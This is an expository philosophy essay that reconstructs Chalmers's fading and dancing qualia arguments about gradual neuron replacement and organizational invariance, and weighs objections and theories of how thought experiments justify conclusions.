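# Gradual Neuron Replacement as Evidence about Whether Consciousness Depends on Its Material

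## The replacement scenario and the question it raises

Gradual neuron replacement is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with artificial parts that perform the same functions, while the person goes on talking and acting as before. Philosophers of mind use it to argue about whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of. They use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, which a brick presumably lacks. They call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels, *qualia*.

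The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the best-known version of the scenario. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans around him, red and yellow uniforms in front of him, and a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Tiny converters on the chip pick up the electrical signals and chemical ions that used to reach the neuron. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and the converters turn the result into electrical and chemical output, so the surrounding cells receive what the neuron would have sent them. The surgeon then replaces a neighboring neuron and joins the two chips with an ordinary digital connection, since they don't need to exchange chemicals. The replacement continues in this way, with biochemistry remaining only along the edge of the silicon, until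 no neurons are left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also matter to the processing, chips replace them too. The body stays connected throughout. At the end, Chalmers, or whoever is now in his place, admires the uniforms and complains about his headache in the same words he would have used without the surgery.

Many people conclude that he is still conscious at the end. If they are right, a silicon system can have everything that consciousness requires, and neurons matter only because they perform a function that something else could perform.

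### What the replacement preserves

The chips preserve what Chalmers calls *functional organization*: the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, described without saying what the parts are made of. To specify one, he lists a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on the input. In symbols, if $s_i(t)$ is the state of component $i$ at time $t$ and $x(t)$ is the input, each component has a rule of the form

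$$s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t), x(t)),$$

and a further rule fixes the output. The material of component $i$ appears nowhere in this. A chip that follows the same rule $f_i$ as the neuron before it leaves the whole list of rules as it was, and so does the next chip, and the one after that. A household heating system shows the same thing on a small scale. It needs a sensor with two states, cold and warm, and a boiler that switches on when the sensor is in the first. A strip of metal that bends with temperature will serve as the sensor, and so will a microchip.

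Any physical system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it into parts. Chalmers calls this fineness the *grain* of the description. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two components, the left and right hemispheres, and two people with quite different minds might match. He therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine all of a system's capacities and dispositions to behave, and thinks that in the brain the level of single neurons probably suffices. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share their organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states at the same time. The states must correspond because, for example, a sleeping twin may have the same wiring as his waking brother but does not have the same experiences.

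The scenario raises the question of whether two functional isomorphs could differ in experience, which they might do in two ways. With *absent qualia*, one has experiences and the other has none, although both speak and act identically. With *inverted qualia*, both have experiences but of different kinds, so that one sees red where the other sees blue, and both call it "red". Chalmers denies that either happens. His principle of *organizational invariance* is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind as the original. This goes further than *substrate independence*, the claim that whether a system is conscious does not depend on what it is made of, provided it is organized in the right way. Someone could accept substrate independence and still think that replacing neurons with silicon would change an experience of red into one of blue.

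Organizational invariance is also closely related to functionalism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by the material that plays those roles. But this kind of functionalism is a claim about what mental states are. Chalmers's principle is more modest, and explaining how much more modest requires distinguishing two senses of "possible".

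### Two senses of "possible"

If someone let go of a cup and it hovered with nothing holding it up, that would involve no contradiction, so it is logically possible. But it is *nomologically* impossible, because the actual laws of nature rule it out. Chalmers thinks the same is true of absent qualia. He grants that an isomorph with no experience is intelligible, and claims only that one cannot exist in the actual world. Its intelligibility is no objection to this claim, just as the intelligibility of a world without relativity is no objection to Einstein. So even someone who thinks experience is something over and above everything physical can accept organizational invariance as a law of nature that links the two.

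Philosophers had tried to find out whether there is such a law by asking directly about outlandish isomorphs, but they reached a stalemate. Ned Block described the population of China organized to carry out the functions of a brain, and thought it would be bizarre if a group mind resulted. John Searle made a similar point about water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Each side has its own intuitions, and intuitions of this sort are poor guides to the laws of nature.

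Gradual replacement turns a person whom everyone agrees is conscious into the isomorph whose consciousness is disputed, through steps as small as one likes. Anyone who denies that the isomorph has experience must therefore describe what happens to the person's experience during the replacement, and Chalmers tries to show that every such description is hard to believe.

### Degrees of dependence on a substrate

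*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (Pober and Schwitzgebel, draft of May 2026) treats the dependence of consciousness on its material, or substrate, as a matter of degree. A cup can be glass or ceramic, and a hard drive can store data magnetically, optically or in solid-state circuits. Being a cup and being a hard drive are therefore *substrate flexible*, but neither is completely independent of its substrate, since nobody can make a cup out of air or a hard drive out of cheese. The scale runs from complete independence, where anything could realize the property, to complete dependence, where only one substrate could. Being a hydrogen atom of the standard isotope comes close to complete dependence.

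Where a property falls on the scale depends on how finely one specifies it. A corkscrew can be made of many materials, but a molded-plastic corkscrew in one particular configuration has to be plastic. Similarly, "having some experience or other" is a coarse property and "having the very experience that Chalmers has of those uniforms" is a fine one, so a material could be good enough for the first but not the second. Pober and Schwitzgebel use this distinction when they argue that consciousness could arise in very different chemistries even if humanlike consciousness could not.

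The replacement scenario isolates one part of this larger topic, because it holds organization fixed and varies only the material. Here, *substrate dependence* is the claim that some difference in material alone, with organization held fixed, can remove or change consciousness. This claim is stronger than the claim that only certain materials can support a humanlike mind. Suppose that only living cells can do what neurons do, because nothing else has the right speed or chemistry. Then only living cells could support a humanlike mind, and humanlike consciousness would fall near the complete-dependence end of Pober and Schwitzgebel's scale. But substrate dependence as defined here would not follow. The material would matter in the way it matters for cups. Air cannot form a cup because it cannot hold coffee, not because it lacks some additional ingredient of cuphood.

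Organizational invariance is the conditional claim that if a system is a functional isomorph of a conscious one, it has the same experiences. Whether silicon can supply such an isomorph is a separate question, and some philosophers and scientists doubt that it can. Chalmers sees no reason in principle why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible, but he is explicit that his principle does not depend on its being possible. If silicon could not duplicate even the local function of a neuron, there would be no silicon isomorphs, and the principle would not apply to silicon. Concluding that a silicon system is conscious therefore requires the further premise that it shares the organization of something conscious. The principle leaves open whether a machine organized very differently from a brain would be conscious.

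### Where the scenario came from

The replacement scenario grew out of a dispute about meaning. In 1980 Searle published his Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives sensible answers in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a machine would also need causal powers equal to the brain's. Zenon Pylyshyn, in a commentary printed with the article, objected that this tied the mind much too closely to protoplasm, and he used neuron replacement to make the view look absurd. If integrated circuits replaced more and more of your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced, you would presumably keep talking as you do now. Pylyshyn argued that, on Searle's view, you would at some point stop meaning anything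 by your words, which would become mere noises that the circuits caused you to make.

Searle replied that he had never ruled out silicon. He thought it was an empirical question whether a damaged brain could be repaired with another substance and keep its powers. He denied that the right program guarantees the right powers. This reply is easy to overlook because later writers often describe Searle as thinking that only neurons can produce them.

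John Haugeland, another of the commentators, imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them from firing, and a demon who stimulates each cell as if its neighbours had fired. Searle answered that her neurons still have the right causal powers and just need some help. Steven Savitt discussed the demon again in the same journal in 1982, in a note on Searle's treatment of the "brain simulator", a device that reproduces the pattern of neuron firings in other hardware. Chalmers lists Pylyshyn and Savitt among the earlier writers who described replacement scenarios.

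*Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) shifts the subject from meaning to consciousness. Tom Cuda argues against people, such as Searle, who accept that the mind is physical but deny that the right functional organization is enough for conscious states. He imagines a man called Fred whose neurons are removed one at a time while homunculi, tiny people, take over their roles. Homunculi are a shrewd choice because a brain full of them is close to Block's population of China, the system that was supposed to be obviously without experience.

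In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), the roboticist Hans Moravec introduced a robot surgeon who moves a patient's mind into a computer. He said readers were free to take this as a thought experiment, but he regarded it as a real and highly desirable prospect. In a passage from his book *Mind Children* (1988) that The New York Review of Books printed, the surgeon works through the brain layer by layer rather than cell by cell. The patient presses a button to switch between a layer of tissue and its simulation until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent and cuts the tissue away. At the end the skull is empty, and Moravec assures the patient that "you have not lost consciousness, or even your train of thought".

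He gives the patient the button as a test, but he decides, as the story's author, whether the patient stays conscious. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle wrote a different outcome, in which experience shrinks away while outward behaviour continues. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, presents the two books as the opposing verdicts on what he calls the brain prosthesis experiment. The operation is much the same in both, so its description cannot settle which verdict is right.

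In 1995, Chalmers argued for the outcome instead of just narrating it. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the final system has no experience or a different kind of experience. He then argues that a rational subject in the intermediate cases would be badly wrong about his own present experience, which he finds very implausible. He calls this a plausibility argument rather than a proof, and writes that an opponent willing to accept this consequence can still reject the conclusion.

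### Being conscious and being the same person

Moravec's patient may worry about whether the system in the machine will have any experience, and also about whether it will be the same person as the patient. People often confuse these two questions, partly because some writers use "consciousness" to mean personal identity, as Wiley and Koene (2016) observe in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*.

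Keith Wiley and Randal Koene address the second worry. They compare gradual replacement with a procedure in which technicians preserve a brain, slice and scan it, and build an artificial brain from the data. Many people think the patient survives gradual replacement but dies in the second procedure, leaving a copy behind. Wiley and Koene reply with an intermediate case in which artificial neurons replace all the biological ones in an instant. They argue that this case does not differ in any relevant way from either procedure, so the verdict on survival should be the same for all three. They also distinguish survival from strict identity, since a man of eighty may have no memories in common with the child he once was, yet nobody thinks the child died.

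Both sides of that dispute assume an answer to the first worry, namely that the artificial brain has a mind. Someone could also believe that the patient ceased to exist halfway through the operation and that a new, conscious person now has his memories.

Gradual replacement also plays different roles in the debates about survival and consciousness. For survival, it may matter that one continuous process leads from the old brain to the new one. In the debate about consciousness, the steps only supply intermediate cases, which an engineer could in principle build separately, without any of them ever having been the same person as another. The discussion below concerns only consciousness.

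Nobody has ever replaced a person's neurons in this way. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and a silicon one in his own head. He says there is no point in performing it because everyone knows he would report that nothing had changed, though he thinks the report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But he would make the same report even if his experience had changed, since the description stipulates that the chips preserve whatever leads him to speak. The experience itself remains in doubt, and every author since Pylyshyn has had to imagine what the person would feel as the silicon spreads. This raises the question of what could justify drawing a conclusion from the scenario.

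## The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments, premise by premise

Chalmers argues for his conclusion by *reductio ad absurdum*. He assumes the opposite and shows that it leads to a kind of person who, he thinks, almost certainly can't exist. In mathematics, a reductio usually leads to a contradiction instead.

Chalmers makes two arguments of this form. The fading qualia argument is meant to rule out an isomorph with no experience, and the dancing qualia argument is meant to also rule out one with a different kind of experience.

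### The fading qualia argument

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, puts the argument in two premises. If absent qualia are possible under the actual laws of nature, then so are fading qualia; but fading qualia are not possible; so neither are absent qualia. This is valid, but each premise has a good deal packed into it. Fully unpacked, the argument is:

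1. Suppose that absent qualia are nomologically possible. Then a conscious person could have a functional isomorph, called Robot, that has no experience because it consists of silicon.
2. A series of systems connects the person to Robot. Neighbours in the series differ by one small replacement, and every member has the same functional organization.
3. Between the person and Robot, vivid experience either disappears in a single step or fades through weaker stages.
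4. It is very implausible that it disappears in a single step.
5. If it fades, then some member of the series is conscious and rational but systematically wrong about his own experience.
6. It is very implausible that such a subject could exist.
7. So it is very implausible that absent qualia are nomologically possible.

Silicon is only an example. If someone thinks Robot lacks experience because of some other feature unrelated to its organization, the series can vary that feature instead.

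If experience disappeared in a single step (*suddenly disappearing qualia*), a surgeon could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers rejects this because it would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any known one, at a seemingly arbitrary point. The remaining possibility is that experience disappears gradually as more neurons are replaced.

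Joe is a system about halfway along the series. At the basketball game he exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, just as the original person does. But if experience fades, he experiences something like tepid pink and murky brown. He claims to see many subtly different shades of red, although most look the same to him. He complains about the noise, which he experiences as a distant rumble, and about his throbbing headache, which he feels as the mildest twinge.

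So Joe's only mistakes are about how intense his experiences are and how many distinctions they contain. He is right that he is conscious, that the uniforms are red and that the crowd is loud, and his visual system still distinguishes wavelengths of light as finely as ever. He cannot discover his mistakes, because any process he might use to check works exactly as it does in the original person.

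The argument does not depend on Joe's experience fading to pink. It might darken towards black instead, or change in some way nobody can imagine. But on any version of fading, the experience must lose its brightness before it vanishes, and lose some of its distinctions before it loses them all. Otherwise everything would vanish at once, which would be a sudden disappearance again.

### Why the argument is about Joe and not Robot

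Robot also says he sees bright red uniforms, and if he has no experience, he is even more wrong than Joe. Chalmers doesn't find this absurd, because in Robot's case there is, in a sense, nobody there to be wrong. Joe, by contrast, has experiences, is paying attention, and reasons as well as anyone. Chalmers thinks conscious beings like Joe can generally judge their own experience accurately. He restricts this principle to rational subjects with unimpaired minds, so he doesn't count people who deny their own blindness as counterexamples.

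In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers proposes, as a law of nature, the stronger principle that consciousness and awareness accompany each other in any system. By "awareness" he means a functional property, roughly that information is directly available for controlling behaviour, including speech. His basic evidence is his own case, where the two match in so much detail that he thinks it can't be chance.

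With that law, he would hardly need Joe. Robot has all the awareness that the original person has, so the law would directly imply that Robot is conscious. But anyone who thinks that silicon can't be conscious will reject the law for exactly this reason. The fading argument is interesting because it needs only a weaker principle, that beings who are already conscious usually know roughly what their experiences are like. Someone could accept this and still doubt that the right functions are enough for consciousness.

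In the familiar cases where experience fades, the functions fade too. Experience fades when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person doesn't believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Experience presumably also gets fainter as one goes back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites, but the functions decline with it. A dog, for example, has a less rich experience of color than a person and is also worse at telling colors apart. Joe's experience, however, is supposed to fade while all his functions stay the same.

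### Could Joe know what is happening to him?

Searle's version of the story suggests a way to reject premise 5, that fading leaves Joe systematically wrong. Searle's patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object. If Joe were like this, he would have true beliefs about his experience but be unable to express them, and premise 5 would be false.

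Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe could support these beliefs. Joe's remaining neurons are among the neurons that supported the thought "Nice basketball game" in the original person, and they are doing just what they did before. Nothing in them corresponds to amazement or a desire to cry out. Searle presumably doesn't think that the chips produce the panic, since he is describing what happens when chips fail to support experience. So unless beliefs can change while everything in the brain functions as before, Joe believes what the original person believes.

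This reply depends on a view about belief as well as a view about experience. Chalmers makes this fairly explicit when he says that Joe judges falsely "on a functional construal of judgment". Someone might object that a belief about red is partly made up of the experience of red, so Joe's belief can't be quite the same as the original person's. But this wouldn't give Joe the horrified thoughts of Searle's patient. At most, his thoughts about his experience would have less content or be less definite than the words he uses to express them.

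If the argument works for silicon, it also works for much stranger systems. Chalmers replaces the neurons with homunculi, as Cuda did, but he also allows people of normal size outside the head, connected to the body by radio. He then has the homunculi take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does everything. The result resembles Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers accepts that this system, including its marks on paper, would have experiences, though he doesn't think the homunculus would have them. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises, but he can answer that they still have to say which one, since every system in the sequence has the same organization.

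### The dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot's qualia might still be inverted, with blue in place of red. Considering the intermediate systems doesn't rule this out. They might have experiences somewhere between red and blue, but these could be as intense as the original ones and contain as many distinctions. An intermediate subject who says he sees a vivid color with many shades would be right. He would call it "red", but so would anyone with inverted qualia, so the intermediate cases are no odder than inverted qualia in general.

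Chalmers therefore puts the two experiences into one head:

1. Suppose that two functional isomorphs could have markedly different experiences. For example, a person sees an apple as red and his silicon isomorph sees it as blue.
2. Then there are two systems in the series between them that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts, but have noticeably different experiences.
3. A surgeon could install the part in which they differ as a backup circuit in one of them, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch would then change one subject's experience.
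4. The subject would not notice, because flipping the switch leaves his functional organization as it would have been anyway.
5. It is very implausible that a rational subject who is paying full attention would fail to notice such a change.
6. So it is very implausible that functional isomorphs could have markedly different experiences.

Chalmers argues for the one-tenth premise in words, but it is easy to write down. Take the systems in which 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the brain is silicon, and call their experiences $e_0, e_1, \dots, e_{10}$. Let $d(e, e')$ be the size of the difference between two experiences, and suppose that a person who had one after the other would notice a difference larger than $\delta$. Going from $e_0$ to $e_{10}$ by way of the others can't cover less distance than going directly, so

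$$d(e_0, e_{10}) \le d(e_0, e_1) + d(e_1, e_2) + \dots + d(e_9, e_{10}).$$

If none of the ten jumps on the right were noticeable, the whole difference would be at most $10\delta$. Red and blue differ by much more than that, so at least one jump is noticeable. This holds however experience changes along the series, smoothly or not.

Chalmers imagines that one of the two systems is himself, who sees red, and calls the other Bill, who sees blue. Bill has silicon chips where Chalmers has neurons in one small region, and is otherwise the same. The surgeon copies Bill's silicon circuit and installs the copy in Chalmers's head. Both circuits always receive the same input, so their states stay synchronized, but only the one selected by the switch sends output to the rest of the brain.

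Before the switch flips, Chalmers still sees red, because the extra circuit plays no part in his processing. When it flips, the silicon circuit takes over. He is then the same sort of system as Bill, except for a disconnected piece of neural tissue, so he sees blue as Bill does. If the switch flips back and forth, his experience "dances" between red and blue.

But he notices nothing. The silicon circuit sends the rest of his brain exactly what the neural circuit would have sent, so the rest of his brain goes through the same states as it would have without the switch. He is no more disposed to say that something strange is going on, and his attention doesn't wander. Chalmers concludes, by the reasoning he used against Searle, that the subject makes no new judgement either, because nothing in the functioning of the brain could correspond to the thought that his qualia had just flipped.

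In the unpublished draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides questions whether the two circuits would keep producing the same outputs. If brain activity is partly random, two isomorphic circuits could start in the same state and soon produce slightly different outputs. Aides compares this to running a partly random program twice to make two videos. Each video looks fine on its own, but someone who watched alternate frames from both might notice that something was wrong. Similarly, the rest of the brain might register the switching between circuits.

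This is a fair point about the engineering, but the subject would only notice a mismatch between outputs, and he would notice the same mismatch if the switch alternated between two circuits made of ordinary neurons. It would not be evidence about whether silicon produces an experience of blue. Chalmers could also require that the circuits have the same random fluctuations, or consider only the occasions on which their outputs happen to match. On those occasions, the subject would be no better able to notice the switch than in the original thought experiment.

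### Absent qualia again, and ordinary brains

Chalmers also uses the dancing qualia argument against absent qualia. If experience weakens on the way to Robot, there will be two similar systems, one with vivid experience and one with tepid. Switching between their corresponding circuits would make a subject's experience go from vivid to tepid and back without his noticing.

In the dancing argument, it matters that the experience becomes tepid and doesn't vanish. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that some scientists take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of discrete frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because nobody would be conscious during them. In the dancing case the subject is conscious throughout, so the dancing argument can't replace the case against a sudden disappearance. If one of the ten jumps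 took a subject from vivid experience to none, flipping the switch would only put gaps in his experience, and it would be much less surprising that he missed them.

Chalmers extends the worry to ordinary brains, where molecules constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. Natural selection would tend to keep those jobs stable, but not the molecular details. If experience depended on such details, everyone's qualia might be dancing right now. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should matter while these smaller changes don't. People rule out dancing qualia in their own case by assuming they would notice, but someone who accepts dancing qualia in the silicon case has given up that assumption.

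This worry applies to fewer views than it seems to. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons can say that the molecular changes leave the neurons alive, and that only a change as large as the one from neurons to silicon makes a difference. Chalmers would call this an arbitrary place to draw the line. Whether it is arbitrary depends on what one thinks consciousness is, and a biologist who thinks it is a biological process would disagree with him.

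### The loopholes that Chalmers concedes

Chalmers lists several differences between isomorphs that the dancing argument can't rule out.

One difficulty for the dancing qualia argument is speed. If an isomorph runs a thousand times faster than an ordinary brain, a circuit taken from it won't work in that brain. Chalmers suggests slowing the isomorph down before performing the experiment. The only remaining possibility is that the change of speed itself alters the experience, and he thinks it would be quite arbitrary if speed could invert qualia when nothing else could.

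Experience might also depend on a person's history. For example, someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might experience green where a physical twin born in the Northern Hemisphere experiences red. The dancing argument doesn't address this possibility, because switching parts of a brain can't change its past. The fading argument can address it, since its intermediate cases may differ in their histories. Chalmers finds the idea implausible because the distant past would have to affect present experience without acting through the person's present physical structure.

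The argument also misses very mild inversions. Between a dark red and a slightly darker red there may be nine intermediate shades, with adjacent shades too similar for anyone to tell apart. In the notation above, the total difference is no more than $10\delta$, so there needn't be a noticeable jump. Replacing more of the brain at each step would help, but if the switch exchanged half the brain, someone could reasonably say that it creates a new person, who would have nothing to notice. Chalmers thinks that 20 or 25 percent might be acceptable, which still permits inversions made up of four or five unnoticeable changes. However, color experience probably depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, the surgeon could exchange that whole area at once, and the argument would cover even the mildest inversion that a person could notice, leaving only those too slight to be of much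 interest.

Finally, a subject might miss a change that he isn't attending to, such as one at the edge of his visual field, so perhaps qualia can invert there. But a green experience at the edge would presumably have to turn back to red whenever he attended to it. Chalmers regards a theory that implies this as extremely unsatisfying.

Chalmers's main argument is about self-knowledge, but he responds to each of these loopholes by saying that it would be odd for the laws of nature to contain that particular exception. His confidence that the loopholes don't matter is therefore only as justified as the general preference for laws without arbitrary exceptions, which he also relies on to reject suddenly disappearing qualia.

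### How strong the arguments are meant to be

Chalmers compares these two plausibility arguments about natural law to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a literal reading of quantum mechanics seems to make a cat in a sealed box neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. The thought experiment doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some do so more easily than others. He thinks theories of consciousness have to account for Joe in the same way.

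The conclusion would remain a claim about natural law even if someone found a hidden contradiction in fading or dancing qualia. Both arguments start from a conscious person, and it is an empirical fact that people with brains like ours are conscious. A contradiction would show that if one system with a certain organization has an experience, every system with that organization must have it too, but it wouldn't show that the first system had to be conscious. Chalmers calls the resulting view *nonreductive functionalism*, because it leaves open whether experience is anything more than organization.

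In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing argument stronger. He thought an opponent might bring herself to accept Joe, the subject of the fading argument, but would find it far harder to accept a subject who misses an immediate and striking change in experience. Mogensen, citing a note Chalmers published in 2010, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

The fading argument has one clear advantage, which is that it only requires Joe to exist with the experiences and beliefs he has at a single moment, whereas the dancing argument requires its subject to remain the same subject while part of his brain is exchanged.

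### One subject or two?

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) attack the dancing argument at just this point. They accept Chalmers's background assumptions, including the principle that consciousness and cognition normally go together. They also agree that it would be very implausible for someone to have dancing qualia and report no change, but they deny that the thought experiment contains such a person.

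Van Heuveln and colleagues call the subject Bob and distinguish two physical systems. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the original visual cortex connected, and SiliBob is the same body and brain with a silicon cortex connected. CarboBob sees the apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue. When the switch flips, Bob's spoken reports stop coming from one system and start coming from the other. The experience changes, in that the system now speaking has a different experience from the one that spoke before, but it doesn't follow that anyone experiences a change. Two witnesses taking turns at a microphone, one seeing red and the other blue, wouldn't notice a change either. According to van Heuveln and colleagues, Chalmers equivocates between a change of experience and an experience of change, and his use of "I" and "you" obscures the difference.

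They think one can reasonably count individuals by physical makeup or by organization, and that each method favours a different side, so they don't insist that there are two people. Instead, they ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change, which avoids the need to count. They give three reasons for answering no.

The most interesting argument is about memory. To notice that the apple has changed color, SiliBob has to compare how it looks now with how it looked before. They suggest that people recall a visual experience by using some of the same mechanisms that produced it, and say that evidence from psychology supports this. If so, SiliBob uses his silicon cortex to recall the red apple, so he remembers it as blue and notices no change.

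They also imagine a switch that destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy made of the other material. It seems clear that the new brain would have no access to the old one's experiences, and they think exchanging only the cortex is no different in this respect. Their last reason combines the other two. Any experience of change must correspond to some physical state of SiliBob, but his physical state is the same as if he had been connected all along, and then there would have been no change to notice.

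Chalmers anticipates the suggestion that there are two subjects by limiting the exchange to a tenth of the brain, because a larger exchange might create a new person. It is hard to believe that someone becomes a different subject when a surgeon exchanges a small part of his visual cortex, and the part can be smaller than a tenth if necessary. The limit also weakens the comparison with replacing the whole brain, since it is meant to exclude cases of that kind.

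The claim that SiliBob experiences no change also doesn't hurt Chalmers's argument if it means only that SiliBob doesn't notice one. Chalmers agrees that the subject doesn't notice, but he finds it incredible that the subject's experience changes anyway. He needs only that the red experience and the blue experience belong to one person, and van Heuveln and colleagues don't show that they belong to two. They do show that he has to assume they belong to one, which is why premise 3 above includes that assumption.

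But the argument about memory still works if Bob remains the same subject throughout. He is rational and staring at the apple, but he doesn't notice that it now looks blue because his memory of how it looked a moment ago has also changed to blue. This makes his failure to notice much less mysterious, which gives a reason to doubt premise 5, that an attentive subject would notice. Chalmers can respond that if memory could mislead people like this, nobody could be sure that their own experience hadn't changed a second ago. That is uncomfortable, but it concerns how far people can trust their beliefs about their own experiences, which is also at issue in Joe's case.

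The table sets out what would have to support each premise.

| Argument | Premise | Kind of support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | A series of isomorphs connects the person to Robot | A principle about laws: the laws of nature allow the intermediate systems |
| Fading | Experience either disappears in one step or fades | The claim that the options are exhaustive: for example, there are no systems for which it is indeterminate whether they have experience |
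| Fading | Experience does not disappear in one step | A principle about laws: they contain no abrupt and arbitrary jumps |
| Fading | If experience fades, Joe is wrong about it | A principle about laws: beliefs don't change unless the functioning of the brain changes |
| Fading | A rational, conscious subject can't be as wrong as Joe | A principle about self-knowledge |
| Dancing | Two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts differ noticeably in experience | The claim that the options are exhaustive: no route from red to blue in ten jumps avoids a noticeable one |
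| Dancing | The switch changes the experience of one subject | The claim that the options are exhaustive: no second subject takes over |
| Dancing | The subject makes no new judgement | A principle about laws: judgements don't change unless the functioning of the brain changes |
| Dancing | A rational, attentive subject would notice the change | A principle about self-knowledge |
| Dancing | Speed, history, mild inversions and unattended experience are not real exceptions | A principle about laws: they contain no arbitrary exceptions |

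## When an imagined case counts as evidence

An ordinary experiment supports a claim because someone sets up a situation and observes what happens. Chalmers, however, draws a conclusion about the laws of nature from a situation he only imagines. Philosophers of science disagree about how imagining a situation could justify such a conclusion. The answer affects how much anyone can learn from the thought experiment about neuron replacement.

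### Arguments told as stories

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that a thought experiment is simply an argument told as a story. He thinks pure thought can't produce new knowledge of the world. It can only transform what people already know, and the only safe way to do that is by deductive or inductive reasoning. Every thought experiment therefore has premises, often unstated, and observation comes in only through them. The thought experiment justifies its conclusion exactly as well as the same argument would if written out plainly.

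Norton tests theories of thought experiments on pairs that give opposite results, and one of his pairs concerns a helicopter rotor. A rotor that pushes a mass of air $m$ downwards every second at speed $v$ produces a lift of $mv$. If the design keeps the speed of the air proportional to the speed of rotation, then doubling the radius and halving the speed of rotation doubles the mass of air and halves its speed. After $n$ doublings the lift is

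$$2^n m \times \frac{v}{2^n} = mv,$$

which is what it was at the start. In the limit, an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn at all still lifts the helicopter. But someone could also start with a small rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and double its size forever. It never produces any lift, so the infinite rotor at rest doesn't either. At least one of these arguments must contain a mistake, and Norton's theory tells people where to look for it: in a false premise or a bad step.

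The jump to infinity is the most obvious possible source of the error, because a quantity can stay the same at every finite stage and still be different in the limit. Neuron replacement is also a long series of steps that each seem to leave something unchanged, but the series is finite, so an argument based on it can't fail for this reason.

Moravec's and Searle's stories, with their opposite outcomes, are another such pair. On Norton's theory, neither story is evidence, because each author put the outcome in as a premise. Chalmers's version does better because its premises don't simply state the outcome. The numbered lists above are the kind of reconstruction Norton has in mind. They leave out the basketball game and the headache. Their main empirical premises are that rational, attentive people can usually tell roughly what their experiences are like, and that the known laws of nature contain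 no abrupt jumps.

All our evidence that people can tell what their experiences are like comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Concluding that Joe can too, when half his brain is silicon, is an inductive step, and someone who already suspects that the material matters has a reason not to take it.

An imagined case can also mislead by relying on an unstated premise. In an ancient thought experiment that Norton traces to the Pythagorean Archytas, a man stands at the edge of the universe and tries to push a stick across it. If the stick goes through, there is space beyond the edge. If something stops the stick, that thing is beyond the edge. Either way, the universe has no edge. That doesn't make space infinite, because a space can be finite and still have no edge, just as a circle is a finite line with no ends. The story presents only two options, a universe with an edge or an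 infinite one, and for centuries nobody noticed the third. Chalmers's premise that experience either disappears in one step or fades could also leave out an option if it is indeterminate whether some brains have experience.

### Insight into laws of nature

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that a few thought experiments do more than rearrange what people already know. His favorite example is Galileo's. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. A musket ball tied to a cannon ball should then fall faster than the cannon ball alone, because the pair is heavier. But the pair should also fall more slowly, because the musket ball should hold the cannon ball back. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed. Galileo reached this result without new observations, and it isn't a truth of logic, since bodies might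 have fallen at speeds that depended on their color. That would have produced no contradiction, because tying two red things together doesn't make anything redder.

Brown concludes that Galileo's readers grasp a law of nature directly, by a kind of perception that doesn't use the senses. He supports this with the controversial views that mathematicians perceive abstract objects such as numbers, and that laws of nature are abstract too. He takes a law to be a connection between properties, such as being a raven and being black. If people can perceive numbers, perhaps they can also perceive laws. He doesn't claim that this perception is any more infallible than eyesight.

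Organizational invariance looks like a good candidate for such an insight. It would be a law connecting two properties, having a certain organization and having a certain experience. Nobody can establish it just by watching behavior. On Brown's view, someone who imagines the replacement and feels sure that the patient stays conscious might be perceiving that law.

But the replacement case doesn't produce a contradiction in the rival theory, which is what makes Galileo's case so impressive. It produces only Joe, who is strange but, as Chalmers admits, not contradictory. Norton's main objection to Brown is also hard to answer here. People know a great deal about when their eyes mislead them, for instance that they see worse in weak light and judge depth poorly with one eye covered. They have no comparable knowledge about perceiving laws. If Moravec seems to see that the patient stays conscious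 and Searle seems to see that he doesn't, Brown's theory offers no way to tell which of them has misperceived.

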